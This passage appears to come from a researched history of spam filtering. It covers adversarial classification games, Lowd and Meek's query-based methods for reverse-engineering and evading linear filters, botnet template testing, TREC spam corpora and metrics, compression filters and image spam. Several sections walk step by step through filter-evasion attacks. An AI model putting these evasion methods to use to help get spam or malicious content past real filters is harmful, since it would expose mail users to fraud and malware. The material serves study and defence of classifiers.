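The gains in utility also depend heavily on very few legitimate messages. With the penalty at 1,000, the adversary-aware classifier scored 1,635 points more than naive Bayes on the mail with added words. Of those points, 634 came from catching 317 more spam messages and 1,001 from delivering one more legitimate message.

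### Why the repeated game went back and forth

Dalvi and colleagues also continued the game for more than a dozen rounds on Ling-Spam, with the spammer adding words. Calculating the best attack on the adversary-aware classifier was too hard, so in each round the spammer trained a naive Bayes filter on that classifier's output and attacked this copy instead. They argued that the substitution was fair because the copy performed about as well as the original. The filter then adapted to the new attack as before.

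The adversary-aware classifier did better than naive Bayes in every round, but the filter's utility kept alternating between two values. For example, the spammer might add "syntax" and "phonology" to all his messages in one round because they are the best good words. The next copy of the filter learns from mail in which most spam contains these words, so they no longer count as good, and the spammer switches to others. "Syntax" and "phonology" then occur almost only in ham again, so in the following round they are the best words to add.

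The cycle depends on each copy of the filter learning only from the current round's mail. A copy also trained on spam from earlier rounds would probably have counted "syntax" as evidence of spam for longer. Retraining on the latest mail, which worked so well in Lowd and Meek's single test, could therefore bring back words that spammers had stopped using.

### What each player has to know

The analysis assumes that both players know everything about each other: the spammer knows the filter's exact weights, and the filter's designer knows the spammer's costs, gains and procedure. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called it "unrealistic" to assume that the spammer has perfect knowledge of the filter. They wrote that in practice he has to learn about it from prior knowledge, observation and experiment, and they studied how many test messages this takes. Lowd had commented on a draft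 of the 2004 paper.

Dalvi and colleagues admitted that the players were unlikely to have perfect knowledge of each other, but thought that each could usually make a rough guess at the other's parameters, and even at his own. They noted that data miners had studied classification with uncertain costs, and listed the extension to games as future work. This argument works better for costs than for weights. A wrong guess at the spammer's budget might mean allowing for 15 added words instead of 20, but a spammer would have to guess thousands of filter weights.

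Assuming that the spammer knows more than he really would is at least cautious, since a real spammer would do less damage to naive Bayes. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, likewise consider full knowledge a pessimistic assumption in games where the spammer sees the filter before he acts, because email providers do not publish the details of their defences.

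The more serious weakness is the assumption that the filter's designer has perfect knowledge of the spammer, which inflates the filter's results. In the tests, the adversary-aware classifier faced exactly the attack it was built to reverse, from a spammer who still believed the filter was plain naive Bayes. The classifier's formula shows two easy ways to get past it.

A spammer could respond by sending the spam unaltered. Every spam in the added-words test had a disguise worth the spammer's effort, so the adversary-aware classifier would have treated the plain versions as messages that no spammer would send. At the lowest penalty, naive Bayes blocked 387 of the plain versions when there was no attack. According to its formula, the adversary-aware classifier would have delivered all 387. The published results do not include this case.

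The other is to change more than necessary. If the spammer in the worked example makes all three changes, at a total cost of 6, his message scores 2.6 below the threshold. A spammer choosing the cheapest disguise would never send that message, so the filter adds nothing to its probability under spam and delivers it. Dalvi and colleagues had rejected equilibria partly because equilibria require an opponent who plays perfectly, but their own filter relies on a spammer who always picks the cheapest disguise. They acknowledged that real adversaries often don't act optimally and that people would always have to intervene.

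The filter also needs training mail that no spammer has tampered with. Biggio and colleagues consider this realistic for a filter trained offline on a controlled collection, but not for some systems that learn as they run. The game also does not cover a spammer who tries to cause false positives, or several spammers acting at once.

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, measured how much it matters if the filter's designer is wrong about the spammer. They represented the spammer's gains and beliefs as probability distributions rather than known values. Their filter weights each possible original message by the chance that the spammer would have turned it into x′, whereas Dalvi and colleagues had counted each message fully or not at all. They tested the filter on 4,601 emails described by 54 words, with a spammer who could add one word. When the spammer's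 estimate of the risk of being caught was close to the designer's assumption, a filter with fixed assumptions did about as well as theirs. As his estimate moved further away, the fixed filter lost accuracy, while theirs stayed above 87 percent. The test was mild because only the spammer's estimate of the risk varied, and he still chose his changes by the expected method.

Other game models relaxed different assumptions. Biggio and colleagues had the filter choose at random between several sets of weights, so the spammer could not be sure which one he faced. If delivery is worth 5 to him and a change that costs 3 defeats only one of two equally likely filters, his expected return is 2.5, which is less than the cost, so he is better off doing nothing. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) gives a more general justification for randomising. Brückner and colleagues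 let both sides move at the same time and found conditions under which the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, but each player in their model still knows the other's costs.

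## How many test messages it takes to get past a filter

A spammer who doesn't know a filter's weights can still send it test messages and see which ones get through. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek asked how many test messages he needs to find a way past the filter that takes almost as few changes to his spam as he would make if he knew the weights.

### Minimal cost and ACRE learnability

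The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. He can submit any other message, and he learns only whether the filter blocks it. He also has a cost function, a(x), which measures how much worse message x is for him than the message he would ideally send. For a spammer, the ideal message is the best sales pitch. If xᵢ is the value of feature i in message x, and xᵢ* is its value in the ideal message, then

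a(x) = the sum of aᵢ × |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name would cost more than removing most other words. If every aᵢ is 1, the cost is uniform, and for a filter that only checks which words are present it is just the number of words changed.

A filter's minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) of any message it accepts. Lowd and Meek called the task of finding an accepted message with this cost adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. A family of filters is ACRE learnable if some method always finds such a message using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the description of the filter and the two starting messages. With n features, for example, the method could use n² queries but not 2ⁿ. If the method only guarantees a cost of at most k times the minimum, the family is ACRE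 k-learnable.

An ACRE attacker needs to find only one message that gets through the filter and is close to the spam he wants to send. He can remain ignorant of how the filter treats almost all other messages. His task therefore differs from the usual one in learning theory, which is to produce a copy of the classifier that agrees with the original on most messages drawn from some distribution.

The difficulty depends on both the filter and the attacker's preferences among messages. If every message suits him equally well, he needs no queries, because he already has one that the filter accepts. At the other extreme, the filter might accept only two messages, and he might have the one that suits him less. He could find the other only by a lucky guess or by searching through up to 2ⁿ possibilities. A filter that blocks messages only when they meet every condition on a fixed list is easy to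 learn. The attacker changes each feature of a blocked message in turn, and every change that gets the message through reveals one of the conditions, so n queries are enough.

### Features that can take any value

Lowd and Meek proved their strongest result for linear filters whose features can take any value, which is roughly true of the proportion of capital letters in a message. As in the good-word attacks, the attacker starts with one message the filter blocks and one it accepts, and changes one into the other, one feature at a time, until the filter's decision changes. The last two versions form a sign witness, a pair that differs in only one feature and shows whether that feature's weight is positive or negative. Finding the pair takes at most n queries, where n is the number of features.

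The attacker then measures the other weights relative to this one. He can set the known weight to 1 or −1, because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number leaves every verdict unchanged. He repeatedly halves the distance between the two messages until he finds an accepted message almost at the threshold, then moves it one unit further to the safe side. From there he changes each other feature separately until the filter blocks the message. If that takes a change of 4 units, the feature's weight is about 1/4.

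Once the spammer knows the weights, he needs to change only one feature of his ideal spam, the one with the highest ratio of weight to cost. Suppose the spam scores 6 above the threshold. Feature A lowers the score by 2 per unit at a cost of 1, and feature B lowers it by 3 per unit at a cost of 2. The total cost is 3 if he changes only A, 4 if he changes only B, and between 3 and 4 if he changes both.

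The spammer's measurements are not exact, so he may choose a feature that is slightly worse than the best. If each search is accurate to within a factor of 1 + ε/4, the final cost is at most (1 + ε/4)² times the minimum. This factor is less than 1 + ε for any ε below 8, so linear filters of this kind are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable. Halving the error takes only about one more query per feature.

### Words that are present or absent

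The Hotmail filters that Lowd and Meek attacked recorded only whether a word was present, so a spammer could add or remove a word but not make smaller adjustments. With such a filter, it may be very hard even to find out whether a word can ever affect the verdict.

Suppose four words have weights of 4, 7, 10 and 15, a fifth has a weight of 0.5, and the threshold is 20. The fifth word can change a verdict only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 20. The nearest totals are 19 and 21, so the fifth word never matters. If the threshold were 21, it would matter, because 4 + 7 + 10 = 21 and the extra 0.5 would get the message blocked. Deciding whether some of a set of whole numbers add up to a given total is called the subset sum problem. It is NP-complete, meaning a proposed answer is easy to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Lowd and Meek used the subset sum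 problem to prove that deciding whether a word has a sign witness is also NP-complete.

The attacker can do without this information. He treats the accepted message as a heavily altered version of his ideal spam, and then brings it closer to the spam in two ways:

- He undoes any single change if the filter still accepts the message without it.
- He replaces any two changes with one new change if the filter still accepts the result.

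Either step lowers a uniform cost by 1. He stops when neither is possible.

Suppose the ideal spam scores 3.0 above the threshold, and the accepted message differs from it in four ways. Removing "free" lowers the score by 1.4, and adding "meeting", "Tuesday" and "thanks" lowers it by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, for a total of 3.4. The attacker cannot see these numbers, but he finds that the filter still accepts the message without "thanks", since the other three changes lower the score by 3.1. The filter blocks the message if he undoes any of those three. He then tries replacing "meeting" and "Tuesday" with "university", which lowers the score by 2.0. The filter accepts this message, which has two changes instead of three, because they lower the score by 1.4 + 2.0 = 3.4.

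This method never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose the best disguise has m changes, the attacker's has more than 2m, and the score has to fall by G. If he undid any one of his changes, the filter would catch the message, so the others together lower the score by less than G. The others include at least m pairs, so the weakest pair lowers the score by less than G/m. The m changes in the best disguise lower it by at least G in total, so the strongest of them lowers it by at least G/m. He could therefore replace his weakest pair with that one change, so he has not finished. If the two disguises share some changes, the same argument applies to the rest.

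The method can still end with more changes than necessary. Suppose G is 3.0 and the attacker has three changes worth 1.1 each, when two other changes worth 1.6 each would be enough. Replacing two of his changes with one of the better ones gives only 1.1 + 1.6 = 2.7, so he is stuck with three changes. The guarantee also requires every change to cost the same, because otherwise one new change might cost more than the two it replaces.

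### Tests on the Hotmail filters

Lowd and Meek tested a faster version of this method on their naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters. It skipped changes that had already failed and tried far fewer pairs. The attacker could use a dictionary of 23,000 words, the 1,000 most common English words in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

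| Filter and word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
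| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The median number of changed words was within 17 percent of the minimum in every case. No run exceeded the minimum by more than 50 percent, although the theorem allows up to 100 percent. The shorter word lists cut the median number of queries by about 90 percent but raised the number of changed words by at most about 50 percent. As in the good-word tests, the maximum entropy filter was easier to get past.

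These figures exclude the 16.3 percent of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6 percent of runs against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a sign witness to start from. The attacker could change only words in the body of the message, and sometimes other features determined how the message was classified, regardless of the body. Lowd and Meek argued that a real attacker could also edit the subject line or start from a different pair of messages, which seems likely, though they did not test it.

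They also admitted that they designed the method to be easy to analyse rather than to keep the number of queries low. It uses all its queries to disguise one spam message, whereas their First-N search needed only about 3,000 queries to find words that would help get many messages past a naive Bayes filter.

### How spammers get answers

Lowd and Meek assumed that the spammer had a test account protected by the filter he wanted to evade. Large spam operations used such accounts. Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, in the winter of 2007 to 2008 and reported their findings in *On the Spam Campaign Trail*. Each computer generated its messages from templates, and the botnet's operators ran test campaigns and kept email accounts to check that new templates would get past filters. The researchers collected more than 170,000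 templates, about 22,000 of them distinct. There were far more distinct templates than campaigns, which suggested to the researchers that the spammers were constantly adjusting their templates to evade filters.

Spammers could also test messages on their own copy of a filter. In *The Underground Economy of Spam*, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues describe data they obtained in August 2010 from 16 servers of another botnet, Cutwail. Each of its control servers ran a copy of SpamAssassin and automatically tested every new template on it, so customers could revise the wording until it passed. These tests were free and no provider could see them, but they were useful only to the extent that the copy resembled the filters recipients used.

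Spammers learned much less about their wording from mail servers' error messages. Storm's computers reported an error code for every failed delivery, but Kreibich and colleagues found that only 4 percent of the failures came at the stage where the sender transmits the text. Stone-Gross and colleagues report that 3.5 percent of mail servers replied to Cutwail's computers that they had flagged the content as spam. Invalid addresses accounted for more than half of Cutwail's errors. Even when a server accepted a message, the sender did not know whether it had gone to the inbox or the spam folder.

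Spammers used remote images, as Graham-Cumming had in his 2004 test. The security blog benkowlab (2017) describes a spambot whose operators sent emails containing a hidden one-pixel image to learn about the recipients before a malware campaign. Kaspersky's *Contemporary spammer technologies* describes test mailings used to remove dead addresses from a mailing list. Neither source shows spammers using this feedback to choose words.

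Denying spammers feedback, the defence that Graham-Cumming recommended, is therefore much harder for a large provider than for the user of a personal filter. The provider can't withhold the results from a spammer who is also a customer, because customers need to see which messages reached their inboxes. Suppressing bounces and errors would also prevent legitimate senders from finding out that the filter had blocked their messages.

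A provider could instead look for the test messages themselves. At 152 messages a minute, the average rate for a computer in the Storm botnet, one machine could send 261,000 queries in about 29 hours, but the provider would see that many variants of one spam arriving at a few accounts. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues note in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) that an attacker's intentions are much easier to infer if he bases his queries on the spam he wants to send. Frequent retraining of the filter might also make his results out of date. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowing how to defeat a filter one day would be of any use the next.

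### Filters with a convex class

Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features estimates every weight, which works only if the filter is linear. Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker can evade a much larger family of classifiers without reconstructing the boundary between accepted and blocked messages. They studied classifiers in which one class is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. Linear filters qualify, and so does a detector that draws a sphere around normal behaviour and blocks everything outside it. If a provider runs several linear filters and delivers only messages that all of them accept, the accepted messages also form a convex class.

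When the blocked class is convex and the attacker wants to minimize a weighted sum of his changes, he can search as follows. He picks a total C and writes test messages that each change one feature of his ideal spam, up or down, by enough to reach C. With D features, this takes 2D messages. If the filter blocks all of them, convexity implies that it also blocks every mixture of those changes, so no disguise with a total of C or less will work, and he tries a higher total next. If the filter accepts one, he has a disguise with a total of C, and he tries a lower total next.

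Suppose the spammer knows that the minimal cost lies between 1 and 16. He first tries 4, the geometric mean, which reduces the ratio between his upper and lower limits from 16 to 4. Four more steps reduce it to 2, 1.41, 1.19 and 1.09, which puts him within 10 percent of the minimum. With 1,000 features, the search takes at most 10,000 queries, or half as many if the filter is linear. The number of queries needed to reconstruct the boundary of a general convex class can grow exponentially with the number of features.

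If the accepted class is convex instead, the disguise that alters the message least may combine several changes, even though the filter blocks each change made alone. Nelson and colleagues used random sampling for this case, and the number of queries grows roughly as D⁵, where D is the number of features. That is polynomial, but for 1,000 features it is on the order of 10¹⁵, far more than any spammer could send.

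The number of queries also depends on how the attacker measures the size of his changes to a message. If he uses straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) and the set of blocked messages is convex, every method needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. By the paper's formula, getting within 10 percent of the smallest change that gets past the filter would take at least about 10³⁷ queries with 100 features. This result is of little help to spam filters, because the researchers consider a weighted sum of changes the natural measure for email.

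A better reason to doubt that spammers could use these methods is that the analysis assumes that features can take any value and that an attacker can test any combination of values. A spammer has to send actual emails, in which a word is either present or absent, and he may not know which features the filter uses. Nelson and colleagues offered the algorithms mainly as a way for analysts to find weaknesses in their own filters. According to Lowd, his later work with Stevens on combinations of linear classifiers showed that non-linear classifiers can be vulnerable to similar attacks.

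### The dispute over the field's origin

Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems, became a large field after Szegedy and colleagues showed, in a paper that began to circulate at the end of 2013, that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network misidentify it. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to the 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues and to Lowd and Meek's work immediately afterwards, and object that many later papers treat Szegedy's discovery as its start. They describe the earlier work as producing the first adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead a classifier) against linear spam filters.

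There is good evidence that the field existed before 2013. Biggio and Roli point to a general classification of attacks on machine learning from 2006, a workshop in 2007 and a regular workshop series that held its tenth meeting in 2017. Huang, Joseph and colleagues already used the field's name in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper based on a 2010 talk, and described it as an emerging field of study.

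The mathematical problem is also the same. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that changes how the network classifies it, and Lowd and Meek looked for the cheapest change to a spam message that gets it accepted. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally changed, because a real attacker would rather be confident of success. But the spam research they credit with founding the field also minimised changes, because each altered word could lose the spammer sales.

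However, Biggio and Roli acknowledge that Szegedy and colleagues, who worked on images, were trying to understand what neural networks had learned, not to continue the work on spam. They expected that changing a network's classification of an image would require visible changes to the object or its background, and were surprised that the changes were almost imperceptible. The spam research had not predicted this. Any reader can see 20 innocent words added to an advertisement, and a filter that counts words would be expected to score the message differently.

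The earlier research also had not settled whether more complex classifiers were vulnerable. As late as 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a non-linear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded for only 0.025 percent of the files, and suggested that the detector's non-linearity protected it. That same year, Biggio, Roli and others showed that attacks designed for non-linear classifiers, including neural networks, could defeat them. Biggio and Roli have a stake in the dispute because the later starting date gives their work less credit.

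The start of the study of adversarial classification could also be dated earlier than 2004. Biggio and Roli mention earlier work in which Matsumoto and colleagues fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of plastic-like materials. Nelson and colleagues cite two studies from 2002 in which researchers disguised attacks on computers as normal activity to get them past intrusion detectors. Graham-Cumming presented his attack on POPFile in January 2004, seven months before Dalvi and colleagues published their paper. Dalvi and colleagues added a formal model of the opponent's costs and choices, and Lowd and Meek then used costs of this kind to count the queries an attacker would need.

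## Testing filters on shared collections of email, 2000 to 2008

To compare filters fairly, researchers needed a shared collection of email, or corpus, in which every message was labelled as spam or ham (legitimate email). In *Overview of the TREC 2005 Spam Track*, Cormack and Lynam (2005) listed the alternatives as testimonials, "warm, fuzzy feelings" and tests that were uncontrolled, unrepeatable and "statistically bogus".

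### Why email is hard to share

Anyone can collect spam, but few people will publish their legitimate mail, because it exposes their correspondents as well as themselves. Researchers found several ways around this. The makers of Ling-Spam took legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and removed all headers except the subject line. For two smaller collections, PU1 and PU3, researchers used personal mail but replaced every word with a number, which protected the writers' privacy but made it impossible to study disguised spellings. According to *Spam Filtering Using Statistical Data Compression Models* (Bratko, Cormack and colleagues, 2006), the SpamAssassin corpus came from the mailing list of that filter's developers.

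American regulators investigating the energy company Enron after its collapse released a much larger supply of email, with more than a million messages and files from the folders of 150 employees. Enron-Spam, a collection published in 2006, combines the ham of six employees with spam from other sources. Cormack and Lynam built a larger collection from the same release, which they describe in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*. They found 43,000 messages with reasonably complete headers, of which only about 5 percent were spam, and added about 50,000 spam messages collected in 2005.

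| Collection | Spam | Ham | Source of the ham | Source of the spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | 481 | 2,412 | Linguistics mailing list | Researchers' own mail |
| SpamAssassin | 1,884 | 4,149 | Developers' mailing list | The same list |
| TREC 2005 | 52,790 | 39,399 | Enron employees | Mostly spam from 2005 |
| TREC 2006, English | 24,912 | 12,910 | Messages found on the web | Mostly spam from May 2006 |
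| TREC 2006, Chinese | 42,854 | 21,766 | Mailing list | Address set up to attract spam |
| TREC 2007 | 50,199 | 25,220 | One mail server | The same server |

### Clues that give away the answer

If the ham and spam in a collection come from different places or years, a filter can score well by learning to recognise the source. Company names identify the ham in the Enron collections, as linguistics terms do in Ling-Spam. This probably explains why "kaminski" and "enrononline" worked so well for Tang and Li.

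In the TREC 2005 collection, the date alone would have separated most of the spam from the ham. Cormack and Lynam therefore rewrote the headers of the added spam so that it seemed to have reached Enron's server in 2001 and 2002, and replaced the real recipients' names and addresses with those of employees. They then ran two filters on the collection and searched the tokens the filters had learned for remaining clues. They found and removed a handful, including incorrect daylight saving time and the wrong versions of server software. This method finds only clues that those two filters turn into tokens and a person then recognises.

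The 2007 collection avoided the problem by including all the mail one server received between 8 April and 6 July. It was the track's first public collection in which ham and spam reached the same server over the same period. But many of the accounts were disused, and others were decoys whose addresses the researchers had published on the web and used to sign up for services, so the mail was still not typical of an ordinary user's.

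Wrong labels can also distort a test. One private collection was the mail of a man known as Mr. X, who had labelled it while using SpamAssassin. Cormack and Lynam ran other filters on it and had a person recheck every message where a filter disagreed with the label. They found 421 spam messages labelled as ham. If left uncorrected, these errors would have increased the measured false positives of the best filters more than tenfold. A wrong label could still survive if every filter agreed with it. *SpamOrHam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) described a website where the public could check the labels of the 2005 collection by voting on its messages.

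### The TREC Spam Track

The American standards agency NIST runs TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, a series of evaluations of search and text-processing systems. Gordon Cormack of the University of Waterloo led its Spam Track from 2005 to 2007. In the first year the track tested 53 filters on 318,482 messages, some of them from three private collections. The owners of those collections ran the filters themselves, so participants never saw the private mail.

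The test imitated the daily use of a filter. A program gave the filter one message at a time, in order of arrival. The filter labelled each message as spam or ham and gave it a score, and the program then revealed the true label so that the filter could learn from it. Many earlier studies had divided a collection at random into training and test messages, which lets a filter learn from mail that arrived after the message it is classifying. Filters in the track could not use the network, so the results do not reflect the use of live blocklists.

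Real users don't correct their filter after every message. In 2006 the track added a test in which labels arrived in batches, after an average delay of 500 to 1,000 messages. Cormack (2007), in *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview*, describes further variants:

- With delayed feedback, the filter received labels for the first several thousand messages and none after that.
- With partial feedback, it received labels only for some users' mail but had to classify everyone's.
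- With active learning, it could choose which messages to ask about, up to a fixed quota.

### One number for every threshold

A filter can block less ham by letting through more spam, so comparing two filters at their own thresholds can mislead. The track instead compared the scores that filters gave to messages. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of spam caught against the share of ham blocked as the threshold falls from its highest value to its lowest.

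Suppose a filter gives three ham messages scores of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.70, and four spam messages scores of 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. These are some points on its curve:

| Threshold | Ham blocked | Spam caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.75 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.65 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

A perfect filter would catch all the spam before it blocked any ham, and the area under its curve would be 1. This filter's curve is 1/4 below the perfect filter's over the first third of the horizontal axis, so the area above it is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, or 8.3 percent. The track reported this "1 minus area" figure, for which lower is better. If no scores are tied, the figure is also the probability that a randomly chosen spam message scores lower than a randomly chosen ham message. In the example, only one of the 12 possible pairs is in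 the wrong order, the spam at 0.60 and the ham at 0.70.

A filter can have a good area figure even if its threshold is badly chosen. Bogofilter had an excellent area figure on the public collection in 2005, 0.048 percent, but because its own threshold blocked almost no ham, it missed 10.47 percent of the spam. The area also includes thresholds that no user would accept. Cormack and Lynam therefore also reported how much spam each filter missed when its threshold was set to block 0.1 percent of ham. By that measure, a version of CRM114 missed 3.46 percent of the spam across all the 2005 mail, and the filter with the best area missed 3.78 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

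### A new leading method every year

A different kind of filter did best in each year of the track:

| Year and collection | Leading method | 1 minus area, immediate labels | Same filter, delayed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005, public | PPM compression | 0.019% | not tested |
| 2006, public English | OSBF-Lua | 0.054% | 0.167% |
| 2007, public | Waterloo's entry | 0.0055% | 0.0086% |
| 2007, private | Online support vector machine | 0.0042% | 0.0568% |

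Andrej Bratko's group at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia built the winning filter of 2005. On the public collection, it put 0.019 percent of pairs in the wrong order, or about one in 5,000. It did worse on the three private collections, where the figure was between 0.069 and 0.285 percent. Cormack and Lynam had expected much larger anomalies, but they found that results differed no more between public and private mail than among the private collections. The filter's better result on the public mail therefore may not mean that some clues remained there.

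On one private collection of 7,006 messages, the same filter missed 91 of the 775 spam messages, 69 of them sexual. It also blocked 10 of the 6,231 legitimate messages, none of which was a personal letter.

OSBF-Lua, written by Fidelis Assis, used pairs of nearby words and was trained iteratively. In 2007 the best filters learned weights for short sequences of characters. Some used logistic regression, the method Lowd and Meek had called maximum entropy. Others used a support vector machine, which chooses weights that separate spam from ham by the widest possible margin. Computing the exact weights after every message is slow, so David Sculley and Gabriel Wachman of Tufts University used an approximate version that trained only on the most recent messages.

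Sculley and Wachman's filters took the first two places on the private mail in 2007. Cormack's entries, some of which used logistic regression, took the first four places on the public mail. Cormack ran the track, and this was the first year he also competed.

Delayed labels did far more harm on the private mail, where the best filter's error rose more than thirteenfold. That filter received labels for the first 20,000 messages and none for the other 142,000, which it classified over a period of months. Choosing which labels to request worked much better. One of the Tufts filters requested labels mainly for messages that scored near its threshold. With 1,000 labels instead of 75,419, its error on the public mail rose only from 0.0103 to 0.0144 percent.

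The collections changed every year, so the figures do not measure progress exactly. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* nevertheless concluded that the best and median filters had improved, that the new mail was no harder to classify than the old, and that "spammers have not defeated filters". The Slovenian group's results support this conclusion. Its best compression filter scored 0.051 percent across all the mail of 2005 and 0.049 percent the next year.

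### Why compression tolerates disguised words

Virus Bulletin cites an estimate of about 1.3 sextillion legible ways to spell "viagra". A compression filter doesn't have to learn each one, because an odd character affects only its predictions for nearby characters.

If the filter's model of spam or ham gives a character the probability p, encoding that character takes −log₂ p bits. The filter computes the average number of bits per character in the message under each model and chooses the class with the lower average.

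Suppose, with invented numbers, that the spam model predicts each letter of "viagra" with probability 1/2, which takes 1 bit, and the ham model with probability 1/8, which takes 3 bits. The word then takes 6 bits under the spam model and 18 under the ham model, a difference of 12. If the spammer writes "v1agra" instead, both models might need 7 bits for the unexpected "1". The spam model also predicts the next two letters badly, at 3 bits each, because the characters before them did not appear in that order in its training data. The final "ra" follows the familiar "ag", so those letters take 1 bit each again. The totals are 16 and 22 bits, a difference of 6, so half the evidence remains, whereas a filter that treats "v1agra" as a new word would lose all of it.

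Bratko and colleagues tested this tolerance by replacing random characters in the SpamAssassin corpus. With 20 percent of the characters changed, the messages were almost illegible, but the two compression filters still classified them respectably. They handled the noise better than Bogofilter did, especially on messages without headers. The test was not much like a real attack, because the noise affected ham as well as spam, and a spammer would disguise the words that most strongly indicate spam instead of random characters.

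They also let each model keep learning as it read the message. Under the ham model, the first "medicine" in a message might take many bits to encode, but later ones take fewer, so a repeated word counts for less each time. For PPM, this halved the "1 minus area" figure on the TREC 2005 collection, from 0.038 to 0.019 percent. It should also weaken the trick of repeating one innocent word a thousand times, but the researchers did not test that trick or the addition of ordinary email passages, which the ham model would compress well.

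When blocking 0.1 percent of ham on the same collection, the two compression filters missed 1.2 and 1.8 percent of the spam, while six open-source filters missed 2.6 to 6.9 percent. One compression filter needed about 800 megabytes of memory and the other up to 2 gigabytes, which discouraged people from using them.

### Recorded spam does not react

The track fixed the messages and their order before testing began, so every filter received the same mail. This made the results repeatable, but spammers could not respond to the filter under test. The spam of 2005 reflected whatever spammers had learned about the filters then in use. A compression filter was therefore tested on messages written to get past word counts and blocklists, and nobody had yet tried to get past compression. The compression filter's advantage might have shrunk if a large provider had adopted it.

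The same doubt applies to the winners of 2007, because the more accurate of Lowd and Meek's filters had also been easier to defeat with test messages. The 2007 filters used character sequences instead of words, so they may have behaved differently, but a test on recorded mail can't show whether they did. To study a spammer who reacts to the filter, researchers such as Dalvi and colleagues had to simulate him by altering the recorded messages.

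In 2008 the Conference on Email and Anti-Spam (CEAS) ran a live challenge alongside a laboratory test similar to TREC's. In the live challenge, filters classified mail as it arrived, so they were tested on that day's spam instead of messages that were months or years old. Spammers also cannot react to a filter tested on recorded mail, and the live challenge only partly solved this problem. Spammers could adapt to the filters that providers were using at the time, but they had little reason to adapt to an experimental filter that was not protecting real inboxes.

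Researchers still use the old collections. Two studies from 2025, one by Tang and Li and the other by Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, tested neural filters on Enron mail, whose legitimate messages were by then more than 20 years old. Researchers can use this mail to compare a new filter with earlier ones, but high accuracy on it is weak evidence of how well a filter handles current spam. Some studies of phishing use newer messages. Dalmiere and colleagues, for example, inspected emails reported in 2024. But researchers can't use a collection of only phishing to measure how much legitimate mail a filter would block.

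## Image spam, 2006 to 2007

Image spam put the sales pitch in a picture. Most email programs displayed attached pictures automatically, so the recipient saw the offer on opening the message, but a filter that counted words had no sales text to score. Spammers often put word salad in the body of the message, which was then the only text the filter could score. Graham-Cumming had already catalogued image spam, but it became common only in 2006.

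Image spam particularly suited people who promoted cheap shares, because their messages needed no link. A spammer who sells drugs has to send readers to a website, and a filter can check the link against its list of known spam sites. A share promoter buys the shares beforehand and sells them when readers' purchases push up the price. Readers buy through their own brokers, so the message only has to name the company.

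### The rise and fall

In *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006) found that 4 percent of about 21,000 spam messages they received from October 2004 to August 2005 had images attached, compared with 25 percent of those from April to August 2006. In SpamArchive, a public collection of spam donated by users, the share rose from 9 percent in 2005 to 17 percent in the first half of 2006. In *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection*, Wang, Josephson and colleagues cite industry reports of a rise from 10 to 35 percent during 2006.

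Most figures for 2007 come from the security company Symantec. Its *Spam Monthly Report, June 2007* (2007) covers January to May. Greenemeier's *New Image Spam Threat Uses PDF Files* (2007), ITWeb's *Spammers are changing tack* (2007) and sccyberworld's *The State of Spam* (2007) report the company's figures for June to August.

| 2007 | Image spam as a share of all spam |
|---|---|
| January, at the peak | nearly 52% |
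| March | 37% |
| April | 27% |
| May | 16% |
| June | 14.5% |
| Mid-July, lowest point | 8% |
| August | about 10% |

The height of the peak is uncertain. The weblog Exchangepedia (2007) summarised an earlier Symantec report that put the peak at 45 percent and the level at the end of January at only 30 percent. One figure may be a daily peak and the other an average. *Symantec Releases May Spam Report* (2007) mentions a history of "wild fluctuation", so a change from one month to the next means little.

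The fall over the half-year is much clearer, and a second company, Marshal, also reported it. techpartner.news quotes Marshal's Bradley Anstis as saying that image spam had been the dominant form of spam in the first quarter of 2007 but had then dropped to its lowest level since July 2006.

### Reading the text in the picture

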